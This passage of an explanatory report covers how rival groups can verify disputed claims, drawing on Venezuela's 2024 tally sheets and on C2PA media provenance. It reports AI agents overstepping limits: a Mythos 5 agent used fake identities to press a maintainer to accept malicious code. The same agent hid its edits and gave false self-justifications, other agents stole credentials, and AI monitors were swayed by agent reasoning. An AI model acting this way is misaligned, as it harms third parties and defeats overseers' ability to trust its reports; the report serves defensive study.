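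The best independent check on the opposition's collection came from AltaVista, a civil society project that ran a parallel vote tabulation. It registered its sample and methods publicly, divided voting centres into seven groups by past support for the government, and gathered photographs of tally sheets from 997 sampled centres. It estimated 66.12% for González and 31.39% for Maduro, with a margin of error of about half a point. González led in six of the seven groups and was almost level in the most pro-government one. Kronick's estimate for the whole country, which allows for the missing machines, also puts González at about 66%.

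| Check | Records | González | Maduro | Where the records came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronick | 25,073 machines | 7,303,480 votes | 3,316,142 votes | Opposition's collection |
| Carter Center | 24,532 machines | 7,156,462 votes | 3,241,461 votes | Opposition's collection |
| AP | Almost 24,000 sheets | 6.89 million votes | 3.13 million votes | Opposition's collection |
| MOE Colombia | 21,952 sheets | 6,392,350 votes | 2,891,553 votes | Opposition's collection |
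| AltaVista | 997 voting centres | 66.12% | 31.39% | AltaVista's own sample |

AltaVista's result is strong evidence against a forged collection. But its sheets came from the same voting machines, so it would not reveal false totals if the machines had printed them everywhere.

### What a forger would have had to do

Forging the sheets after the vote would have meant producing some 25,000 of them within days, with plausible signatures, codes and vote totals. The photographs would also have had to look as if thousands of people had taken them on different phones, as the published ones did. Maduro's party had representatives at the polling stations with their own copies, and any of them could have exposed a forgery by producing a different sheet. By late August 2024, Kronick knew of no credible case of this happening. Videos from election night also appear to show poll workers reading out the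 results, and the numbers match the opposition's sheets.

The other possibility is that the machines printed false tally sheets on election day. The opposition would then have had to hack or recruit Ex-Cle, the company the council had chosen to supply the machines. The software would have had to switch votes on the tally sheets while printing correct slips for voters. Statistical tests might not reveal this because, as Kronick points out, a program could move votes in a way that fitted each area's political history and left no odd patterns in the digits.

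The hand count makes such a scheme implausible. Poll workers probably opened thousands of boxes and recorded the slips on paper forms, which went back to the council. If the slips had shown more votes for Maduro than the tally sheets did, the government would have had proof and a strong reason to publish it.

This part of the case has a weakness, because it relies on what the government failed to produce. The opposition's app did not collect photographs of the hand-count forms. When Kronick asked, the campaign found several dozen that representatives had happened to take. All the legible ones matched the tally sheets, but this is a small sample for an election with 30,000 machines. Triple congruence was never fully demonstrated in 2024 because the council withheld the totals and most of the hand-count forms.

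### The government's objections

Maduro and his campaign manager argued that the opposition's sheets lacked signatures from council staff, poll workers and party representatives. Garcia Cano and colleagues respond that soldiers, police and government supporters had kept some opposition representatives out of the polling stations, where they would have signed. That explains missing signatures from opposition representatives but not from officials. The originals the Carter Center examined had the signatures of polling staff and party representatives. The government also called the sheets forgeries, without presenting evidence or releasing its own party's copies.

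The council's excuse for not publishing was a cyberattack. It first said that an attack had delayed the transmission of results. But it had earlier said that the transmission network was isolated from the internet, and it also said that it had received 80% of the results by midnight. It later said that the problem was an attack on its web server. The Carter Center notes that the council could have given the parties the figures on a flash drive.

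The council also cancelled three post-election audits. One would have examined how results were transmitted, and another would have compared the machines' memory, the tally sheets, the paper slips and the central records for a random sample of machines.

Maduro instead asked the country's highest court to review the result, and on 22 August it confirmed his victory. The court excluded opposition representatives and published neither its method nor the evidence. The public could not repeat its check, but anyone with a phone could scan one of the opposition's QR codes.

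### What the proof changed

The sheets made it hard for other governments to accept the official result. More than 20 countries and international organisations called for the full figures, as did the leaders of Brazil and Colombia, who had been on good terms with Maduro. Within days, the United States recognised González as the winner.

But Maduro stayed in power. A Venezuelan rights group counted more than 1,500 arrests by 20 August, and in September González fled to Spain. Venezuelans had the kind of public signal that matters in Fearon's model, and many of them protested, but the government still had the courts and the security forces on its side. The original sheets also left the country, for a vault at Panama's national bank, according to La Prensa's *El día en que Panamá se convirtió en custodio de las actas* (2026).

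US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, but González still did not take office, and Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. In July, two years after the vote, Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026) reported that the council had still not published the results. Machado came back from exile in October and, according to Acento's *María Corina Machado anuncia que llevará a Venezuela las actas electorales*, promised to bring the sheets home. She and González are now asking for a new election in 2027. No date had been set as of 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026).

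### Copies in many hands before the dispute

The opposition could prove its case because the voting machines had printed result sheets, and rival parties had a right to copies, before anyone knew who had won. Without those copies, volunteers could not have reconstructed 25,000 results from memory once the council refused to publish them. The raid on the opposition's headquarters came too late to suppress the sheets, because voters had been looking them up online for days.

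Many AI systems leave a coalition in a worse position than the Venezuelan opposition. The fullest record of what a chatbot told its users may be on the operator's servers, much as the electoral council held the complete Venezuelan results. To create an equivalent of the tally sheets, users in several rival groups would have to save the answers as they receive them, preferably with the operator's digital signature so that the operator cannot later deny giving them.

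A coalition is most likely to secure such an arrangement while the operator still expects to benefit from it. According to Kronick, Chávez accepted a system with a paper trail because he was winning elections and wanted to defend his victories against false accusations. An AI company confident in its product might agree to signed records for the same reason.

The coalition should also collect every record that a later argument will depend on. The González campaign gathered the tally sheets well but overlooked the hand-count forms. An instruction in the app to take one more photograph, of the hand-count form, would have given the campaign direct evidence that the machines had counted correctly.

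## Choosing which claims to check, and what the deceiver may control

The Venezuelan opposition had to establish how many votes each candidate had received. A dispute about an AI system usually involves more than one disputed fact. Suppose an automated purchasing service quotes a union £95 for an item and an employers' association £80. The union proposes a boycott, and a message arrives saying that the employers will join. Before acting, the union needs to know what the item cost that day, what the service told the employers, whether the service can tell the two buyers apart, and whether the employers really sent the message.

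### Four kinds of claim

Each of these questions concerns a different kind of claim, and different people hold the evidence for it.

| Kind of claim | Who holds the first-hand evidence | Independent trace | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in the world ("The item cost £80 on 3 March") | People and organisations that were there | Invoices, other buyers' receipts, photographs from several devices | Trace records to their source; sign new recordings at capture |
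| What an AI system can do ("It can recognise a union buyer") | The developer and any testers with access | Other testers' results on the same version | Independent evaluation |
| What an AI system did ("It quoted the union £95") | The operator, in its logs | Users' saved copies; records of people and companies the system dealt with | Compare those copies with a log that the operator cannot quietly rewrite |
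| What coalition members said or agreed to ("The employers will join the boycott") | The members themselves | Signed copies in other members' hands | Check signatures; confirm through a second channel |

The operator's logs are rarely the only record of what a system did. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected that AI agents had broken into its systems, according to the company's notice in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

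Proving that a system can do something is easier than proving that it can't. One successful test shows that the service can recognise a union buyer, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers set the wrong task, or that the service recognised the test and hid the ability.

A coalition cannot check everything. WFD tells funders to ask whether a PVT is necessary if the parties already trust the electoral authorities. It also warns that monitors without a clear purpose may not know what to do with their projection. By the same reasoning, a claim is worth checking if the answer would change what members do, and if they disagree about it or a deceiver could make them disagree. The union and the employers may never agree on whether the service meant to discriminate, but they can leave that question open if both would cancel their contracts over the false price alone.

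### What elections provide and AI systems lack

A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) needs a complete list of polling stations. It also needs a local record that ordinary people can read, which is why Brothers and colleagues say the method may be impossible where officials move ballots elsewhere before counting them. Observers need a right of access. Under the Carter Center's election standards, candidates' agents and accredited observers should be allowed to watch the counting and tabulation, and ACE Project recommends that the law make tally sheets public. Finally, monitors need an official figure to test.

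| Condition | What happened in the world | What an AI system can do | What an AI system did | What members agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of units | Sometimes, as with registered factories | Missing: nobody can list every possible task | Only the operator has one | Met if members number their decisions |
| Readable local record | Often, but scattered | Met if testers publish their transcripts | Partly: users can save their own answers | Met if members sign a written text |
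| Right of access | Depends on the place and the law | Partly: anyone can test a public version | Mostly missing | Met if the founding agreement grants it |
| Official figure to test | Sometimes, as with official statistics | Often: developers publish test results | Rare | Met: the signed text |

The coalition's own decisions come closest to election conditions because members can write the rules themselves. An election observer with a legal right to watch a count does not have to negotiate with officials first, but access to evidence of what an AI system did usually depends on the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, receives the models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given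 the non-profit evaluator METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate several hacking incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

Even with access, investigators may have more material than they can read. A tally sheet takes a minute to read, but Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

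If there is no official figure, the coalition can borrow a less demanding method from election monitors, which Brothers and colleagues call sample-based observation. Observers report how the voting and counting went at a random sample of polling stations, but they do not collect the results. They need less precision, because it hardly matters whether 92% or 93% of stations opened on time, whereas one percentage point can decide an election. A coalition could use the same method to estimate how often a purchasing service misquotes prices, even if the operator has never published an error rate, though it would still need a fair way to choose which purchases to check.

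### A deceiver that only speaks

The right method also depends on what the deceiver controls. The weakest deceiver can only talk to people. A stronger one can also forge media and identities. An even stronger one might control members' communication channels, compromise their devices and signing keys, or influence the people and tools that do the checking.

Conversation alone can be quite persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which either an AI model or a human tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an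 AI about something non-political.

The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the AI still beat them by about four points.

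The AI lost this advantage when the researchers limited its messages to a debater's length and speed. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation in normal use and 12 under the restriction. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

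The effect extended to donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to professional fundraisers who knew the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by just under 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A temporary effect could still decide a coalition vote, because the vote takes place on one day. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may be harder to persuade when they can consult colleagues they know. The researchers also told the models to persuade with information, not to deceive, so the study measures an ability that a deceptive system could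 use but provides little evidence about how often one would.

At 37 claims per conversation, a hundred conversations contain about 3,700 claims, far more than a coalition could check. It could instead check one randomly chosen claim from each of 200 randomly chosen conversations, which would estimate the share of false claims with a margin of error of about seven points at 95% confidence (1.96 × 0.5 / √200). It could also limit the length of any AI-written submission to its meetings and give members time to check it before they vote. Nobody has tested this in a real organisation, but it follows from the result for the slowed-down AI.

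### A deceiver that forges identities

In August 2026 the UK institute AISI reported that an AI agent had invented people to deceive a real person. According to its *Incident Report*, staff had run a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

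In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, where volunteer maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who had become suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

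AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a configuration that ordinary users do not get. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI says the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same thing when they had everything they needed. AISI cannot say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

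The figures do not give a reliable rate of misconduct because the runs were not independent. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The agent's explanations were no more reliable than its fake identities. In a follow-up, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. Researchers repeatedly edited the summary to say that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express. It would also agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that all the models tested gave invalid reasons when researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos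 5's invalid reasons always supported continuing the task. Although these experiments covered only hacking exercises, a coalition should not accept a system's account of its own conduct without records from another source.

The same trick would work well against the five groups from the earlier example, who need at least four participants to succeed. A deceiver could write to each group in the name of the others, falsely promising or withdrawing support. The groups can protect themselves by exchanging public keys in person before any dispute and ignoring unsigned commitments. They should also count confirmed members rather than messages, because one program may be posing as ten supporters.

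AISI's account describes invented people, but not forged photographs or recordings. A deceiver that could forge these too would fool anyone who judges evidence by how convincing it looks, but it would still have to explain why nobody else who was present has a matching record.

### Control of channels, keys and checkers

A deceiver that controls a channel can delay a message, alter it or show different versions to different readers. An AI assistant that summarises a union's email could alter a message from the employers by leaving out one sentence. No documented case shows an AI system using such control on its own initiative to divide a group. People have already controlled channels for political ends, as the Venezuelan government did when it announced a block on X and Signal. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that the companies that supply persuasive AI could decide which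 positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to those models. If a deceiver controls one channel, members can compare the hashes of their documents over another.

Theft of keys is better documented. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents behind the Hugging Face attack also obtained secret keys and credentials inside OpenAI that gave access to computer systems and data. There is no public case of an AI system stealing a group's signing key and issuing false statements with it, but this theft makes the possibility hard to dismiss. If it happened, signatures would prove nothing, and members would have to rely on copies exchanged before the theft, paper records and speaking to one another directly.

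An AI system can also influence the checkers, even unintentionally. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' conduct, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. Anthropic says its internal systems would have immediately flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI tests, but acknowledges that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look justified. Neither case shows an AI system deliberately recruiting or corrupting an outside investigator, which remains hypothetical.

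A coalition that prepared for all of these powers on every claim would never finish a check. On the evidence so far, it should assume for every claim that the deceiver can speak persuasively and use false identities. It can reserve the more demanding precautions, against stolen keys and misled checkers, for claims that would trigger something hard to reverse, such as a strike or the shutdown of a service that hospitals use.

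### Proposals for protecting shared knowledge

Researchers sometimes use the term "epistemic security" for protecting a society's ability to reach well-founded beliefs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threat to this ability called "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence. A chatbot delivers a finished answer without showing uncertainty or conflicting sources, so the reader has little reason to look for either. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this description, since participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

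*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents could act as an "epistemic backstop" that protects people from some forms of manipulation and deception. They could also train users to check information, through designs that make them stop and reflect or by showing them material they would not have looked for.

A personal assistant of this kind could well help an individual spot a false price, but it does less for a divided coalition. If each of five groups asks its own assistant whether the service lied, they may get five different answers, and even matching answers would not be common knowledge. The groups would still need a shared finding and a way to inspect the evidence for it, and they would have to trust whoever supplied the assistants.

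### People who use AI to deceive

This planning may seem directed at the wrong opponent, since people already have motives to deceive unions, voters and customers, and AI gives them a cheap way to do it. Hackenburg and colleagues name disinformation, coercive influence campaigns and scams among the likely uses. Anthropic said in an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals of its own. The AISI incident also depended on human decisions about internet access and safeguards.

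Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should consider the risk of losing control of such models as well as the risk of misuse. The AISI incident supports them on one point, since none of the people who made the deception possible had asked for it. Anthropic's assessment also reports that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task, and a system can lie to a maintainer for three days without having lasting goals.

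Human misuse may still be the more common problem, but nobody has the data to compare the two. Most of the coalition's checks work the same way in either case. For example, a forged commitment from the employers fails a signature check whether a rival company or a purchasing agent wrote it. The difference matters most when the coalition decides how far to rely on the operator. If a system deceives people against its operator's wishes, the operator's logs may be the best evidence available, as AISI's were, but an operator that wants the deception has good reason to alter them. A coalition that can't tell which is the case should collect its members' own copies before asking the operator for the logs.

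## Tracing images, recordings and documents to their source

The copies that coalition members save will include photographs, screenshots and recordings, all of which AI tools can now fake convincingly. Suppose the union wants to show that the item in its £95 quote cost £80 elsewhere that day. On 3 March, a local newspaper photographed a wholesaler's price board showing the £80 price. The employers see the picture online after it has been copied several times. They want to know whether it came from the newspaper and whether anyone has changed the price since.

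The main industry standard for tracing media files to their source comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Software that follows the standard attaches a **manifest**, a signed record of origin and edits, to a media file. The public name for these records is Content Credentials.

### From the newsroom to the reader

Some cameras can sign a photograph as they take it, but this newspaper's cameras cannot, so the record begins when a picture editor opens the file in software that supports the standard.

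The software first writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions (C2PA, 2025). These might cover the time, the place and the type of camera. They must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the picture data. The software then lists the assertions in a single record, called the claim, and signs it with the newspaper's signing key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which is usually inside the image file.

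The hash ties the manifest to this one picture. If someone changes 80 to 95, the hash no longer matches, and if they also replace the hash, the newspaper's signature is no longer valid.

The software can also obtain a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the picture and its manifest existed by a given time. Without one, the manifest becomes invalid when the newspaper's certificate expires. An editor who is offline can add the timestamp later, while the certificate is still valid. C2PA also recommends storing evidence that nobody had revoked the certificate when the editor signed.

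The next morning, a web editor crops out the ceiling and brightens the board. When she exports the image, her software creates a second manifest with its own hash, list of actions and signature. The software identifies the earlier version as the "parent", checks its manifest and records the outcome. If she had pasted in part of another photograph, the software would have listed that as a component. C2PA advises making a new manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because a long chain is harder to check.

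The chain can still have gaps. If one editor uses a program that ignores the standard and a colleague then signs the result, the new manifest may be valid even though a step is missing, leaving the reader to rely entirely on the last signer.

An employer who receives the file can upload it to a free checking site. The site verifies the signature, checks the newspaper's certificate and computes the hash again. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results for an intact or unlabelled file:

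- **Valid:** nobody has altered the picture or its manifest since signing, but the signer may not be on C2PA's approved list.
- **Trusted:** the file is intact and the signer is on the list.
- **No Content Credentials found:** either nobody attached a manifest or someone removed it.

### Who decides which signers count as trusted

C2PA maintains a trust list of certificate authorities that meet its rules, and checking software labels the newspaper "trusted" if its certificate comes from one of them. This label doesn't establish that the newspaper is honest or show whether the wholesaler put up a false price for the photograph to show.

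Authorities join the list through a conformance program, which C2PA launched in June 2025. The program also assesses products that create or check manifests. By 14 May 2026, C2PA had passed 54 products from 31 companies, and others were waiting. Each certificate now records a security level, which reflects how well the signing product protects its key and the content it signs. An earlier, temporary list closed to new entries on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Files signed under it while the certificate was valid still pass, but only under the older rules.

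Rival groups may object to who controls the list. Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok joined in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). A coalition investigating one of these companies would rely on a list that the company helps govern.

Under C2PA's threat model, checking software may accept signers from a user's own "address book", or only those from a fixed set. The five groups could therefore ignore the official list, agree on a short list of newspapers, laboratories and members, and exchange keys with them in person.

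### Watermarks and fingerprints

A manifest is easy to lose, so engineers have two other ways to connect a copy with its original. An **invisible watermark** is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound, usually carrying an identification number. A **fingerprint** is a "soft hash", a short code that, unlike an ordinary hash, changes little or not at all after small changes to the picture. A fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, but somebody has to keep a database of originals to compare it with.

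| Method | What it survives | How it fails | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Copying of the exact file | A screenshot or a platform's own copy loses it | This signer signed exactly this picture |
| Invisible watermark | Often screenshots, resizing and compression | Skilled attackers can remove or forge it | The picture probably derives from the marked one |
| Fingerprint | Format changes and small edits | Different pictures can share a fingerprint | The picture resembles one in the database |

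Changing the price from 80 to 95 invalidates the manifest, but a watermark could well survive and the fingerprint might not change at all. Either could lead the employers to the newspaper's original record, where they would see the true price. But if they took a match as proof of authenticity, they would accept the forgery.

Watermarks are also a problem for groups that distrust each other. Attackers can test altered pictures on a public detector until they learn how to defeat it, while a private detector requires everyone to trust whoever runs it. In October 2025, OpenAI kept its detector for the hidden marks in Sora videos private, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

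C2PA combines the methods. The newspaper stores a copy of the manifest in a database, and a watermark or fingerprint helps readers find that copy if the attached manifest is lost.

### Microsoft's study of 60 possible results

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), examines how much a checker can safely conclude from such a combination. It assumes favourable conditions in which an AI company creates and signs the media on secure servers, adds a watermark and keeps linked databases of manifests, watermark numbers and fingerprints.

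The researchers then listed the results a checker might get after various attacks and errors. The manifest can be missing, present with a matching hash, or present with a hash that doesn't match. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results. Some combinations cannot occur, and the published table contains 60, of which 20 are labelled "high confidence".

These 60 combinations all involve the same three methods and differ only in the results, although The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes them as combinations of methods. The combinations aren't equally likely, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no detectable credentials until more software supports the standard.

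A file can reach high confidence in only two ways. In 16 of the combinations, it has a valid manifest from a trusted signer and its hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does. Both ways require an exact match, so the watermark can restore high confidence in a picture whose manifest somebody removed, but not in one that a platform has resized or compressed, because that changes the picture data.

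High confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer made the statements attached to it, whether or not they are true. If Microsoft generated and signed an image on its own servers, it can also vouch that AI made the image. A conventional offline camera cannot support the same confidence unless its hardware protects the signing process.

Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results. A specialist who finds a watermark without a matching hash can infer that somebody has probably edited the file, but an ordinary viewer may take the watermark as confirmation that the picture is genuine. They would give investigators access to the lower-confidence results, and a coalition's investigators should ask for that access. For the union and the employers, the most useful finding might be that the picture closely resembles one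 the newspaper published but shows a different price on the board.

The study analyzes possible outcomes and does not measure how often attacks succeed on real files. Microsoft also co-founded C2PA, though the researchers acknowledge the limits and expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three methods. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor who did not take part, told MIT Technology Review that industry-wide adoption would make it significantly harder to deceive the public but would not solve the problem. The Decoder reports that Microsoft made no binding commitment to follow the recommendations in its own products.

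### Making real pictures look fake, and fake ones look real

An attacker can also exploit these checks to make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack.

An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph without forging anything. In the study's example, the attacker loads a real photograph into an AI editing tool and uses its "fill" or "erase" feature to make an insignificant change. The tool signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the image. A platform that reads only the watermark may then label the whole picture as synthetic, leading viewers to dismiss it. To discredit the price photograph, someone could erase a scuff mark from the wall beside the board.

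Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of the picture was edited, along with a small version of the original where possible. C2PA calls the edited area the "region of interest". A viewer who sees an outline around the spot where the scuff mark was removed can tell that the edit doesn't affect the price. An outline around the price would be a reason to reject the picture.

This only works if the editing tool records the edited area and the platform keeps the details. Attackers can also paste AI-generated pixels into a picture without the AI edit appearing in its history.

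An attacker can make a synthetic picture look genuine by removing its manifest and watermark, taking a screen capture, adding a false statement that a camera took it, and signing the result with a stolen certificate. A good checker rejects the picture once someone has reported the theft and the trust list reflects it, but until then the picture may pass.

A cruder attack changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster appears to be happening now. Verification software can prevent this by ignoring unsigned dates.

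### What happens on social media

C2PA designed manifests to reveal tampering, but they don't prevent complete removal, and even ordinary handling can strip them from a file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that a Sora video kept its credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

Platforms also remove manifests. In October 2025, The Washington Post posted one Sora video with valid credentials on eight social platforms. All eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube gave any notice that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

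The news site Indicator ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. A later audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos and found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

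Both audits measured whether platforms label AI content, but the employers want to confirm that a photograph is genuine. The Post's finding matters more to them, because they have nothing to check if a platform removes the manifest. The newspaper should therefore keep the signed original on its own website, and the groups should compare that file rather than copies from social media.

There is little evidence on how viewers interpret the labels. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, but this finding concerns only labelled content. Young and colleagues say researchers still need to study how people respond to a mixture of media with and without credentials. Even on the best platforms in Indicator's second audit, a viewer who assumed unlabelled pictures were genuine would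 have accepted one AI post in three.

### Labelling laws in the EU and California

Some of this support is becoming compulsory. Young and colleagues summarised the main requirements as they stood in January 2026.

| Starting date | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | AI providers, EU | Mark synthetic audio, video, images and text so that machines can detect it, as far as technically feasible |
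| August 2026 | AI providers, California | Add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large platforms, California | Detect and display provenance data, and keep it where technically feasible |
| January 2027 | Sites that host AI systems, California | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosures |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders, California | Offer users a hidden record of origin on newly produced devices |

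Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The dates need checking against the official texts. California was still amending its AI Transparency Act in January, and the Post had reported that the platforms' duty would begin in 2026.

California law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that novices can already remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. They also worry that platforms may comply by displaying unsigned metadata that anyone can edit. People who use open-source models to deceive can avoid the marks altogether. The platforms' duty to keep provenance data may be the most valuable provision for a coalition, since it could stop platforms from removing a newspaper's manifest.

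### Leaked documents and anonymous sources

Suppose an employee of the company behind the purchasing service gives the newspaper a memo about charging unions more. C2PA manifests work with PDF and Office files, and software can store a manifest separately when the file format can't contain it. But the company won't sign the memo for the employee leaking it. Text watermarks aren't a reliable substitute, because paraphrasing can remove them and detectors perform poorly on short passages.

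The newspaper can add its own signature to the memo, with a timestamp and a statement of how it checked the document. The signature proves that the newspaper vouches for exactly this text and had it by that date, but not that the company wrote it. A group that distrusts the newspaper could ask a second newsroom to examine the evidence.

This arrangement can also protect the employee. C2PA makes statements of identity optional and allows pseudonyms. When the newspaper builds on the employee's file, its software can remove sensitive assertions but must record the removal. It may not remove the history of actions or the hash. The newspaper therefore has to check that the remaining history doesn't point to the employee, or publish a fresh copy without the original manifest. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that real products could override the standard's privacy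 protections.

People who check a file may need protection too, because if its manifest refers to data on a remote server, the server's owner can record their internet addresses. C2PA acknowledges in its threat model that this could put lives at risk in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain material. Checking software can validate a manifest without retrieving the remote data, and groups at risk should use it that way.

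### Genuine pictures with no credentials

C2PA advises caution with any file that lacks credentials, and the World Privacy Forum points out that their absence can make people trust a file less. A coalition that rejected every such file would make deception easier, because an opponent could discredit a genuine recording by removing its credentials. It would also exclude witnesses who don't own a device that can attach credentials, including people who film human rights abuses.

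A missing manifest should therefore count neither for nor against a picture. The employers can instead look for independent support of the kind the Venezuelan tally sheets had. A dated invoice from another of the wholesaler's customers might be better evidence than the newspaper's signature, because it would show that somebody had bought the item for £80.

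## Signing photos and recordings when the device or key may be compromised

The newspaper's signature on the price photograph dates from when an editor opened the file. Anyone who doubts what happened before that, on the photographer's camera or memory card, has to rely on the newspaper's word. Some cameras and phones avoid this problem by signing each picture as they take it. Suppose the union and the employers each send an observer with such a phone to the wholesaler on 4 March, and both photograph the price board. Neither group then needs to trust the newspaper, but both have to trust the phones, the companies that made them and whoever certified their keys.

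### From the lens to the signed file

A deceiver can interfere at every step from taking a photo to having its signature accepted. Light from the price board passes through the lens onto a sensor, which turns it into numbers. The device's built-in software, or firmware, turns the numbers into a picture. A signing program then computes the picture's hash, adds the time from the device's clock and has the device sign both with its secret key. Other people accept the signature because a certificate authority has vouched for the key.

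| Step | How a false picture can acquire a valid signature |
|---|---|
| Scene | Someone puts up a fake price board or photographs a screen |
| Sensor | An attacker feeds in data between the lens and the processor |
| Firmware | The camera accepts a picture from elsewhere and treats it as its own |
| Signing program | Another program uses the key, or adds false statements to the record |
| Key storage | A thief copies the key and signs pictures on another computer |
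| Clock | The owner sets the wrong date |
| Certificate authority | An impostor persuades it to certify a key |

Signing at capture cannot reveal a staged scene. C2PA gives the example of a camera pointed at a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, but viewers may think they are looking at a real event.

Sony's Camera Verify service tries to detect pictures of screens by checking that the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. News organisations already had access to a test version, and Sony opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. The check uses depth information that the camera records with the picture, according to Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026). The service covers still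 pictures from ten camera models but not video, and it does not guarantee that what a picture shows is true.

A commentary in heise online's *Photo news* argues that photographing a screen achieves little, because viewers also consider who took the picture, where and when. That may be true for a well-known photographer from a large agency, but the employers don't know the union's observer.

A depth check also does little to authenticate evidence about an AI system, because the subject of the photo is often a screen. If the union photographs its £95 quote, the check can confirm that the words appeared on a flat surface, but not whether the purchasing service sent them or someone typed them into a copy of the page. The union would do better to request the quote while an employers' representative watches, and then let her request one herself.

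### How the Pixel 10 protects its keys

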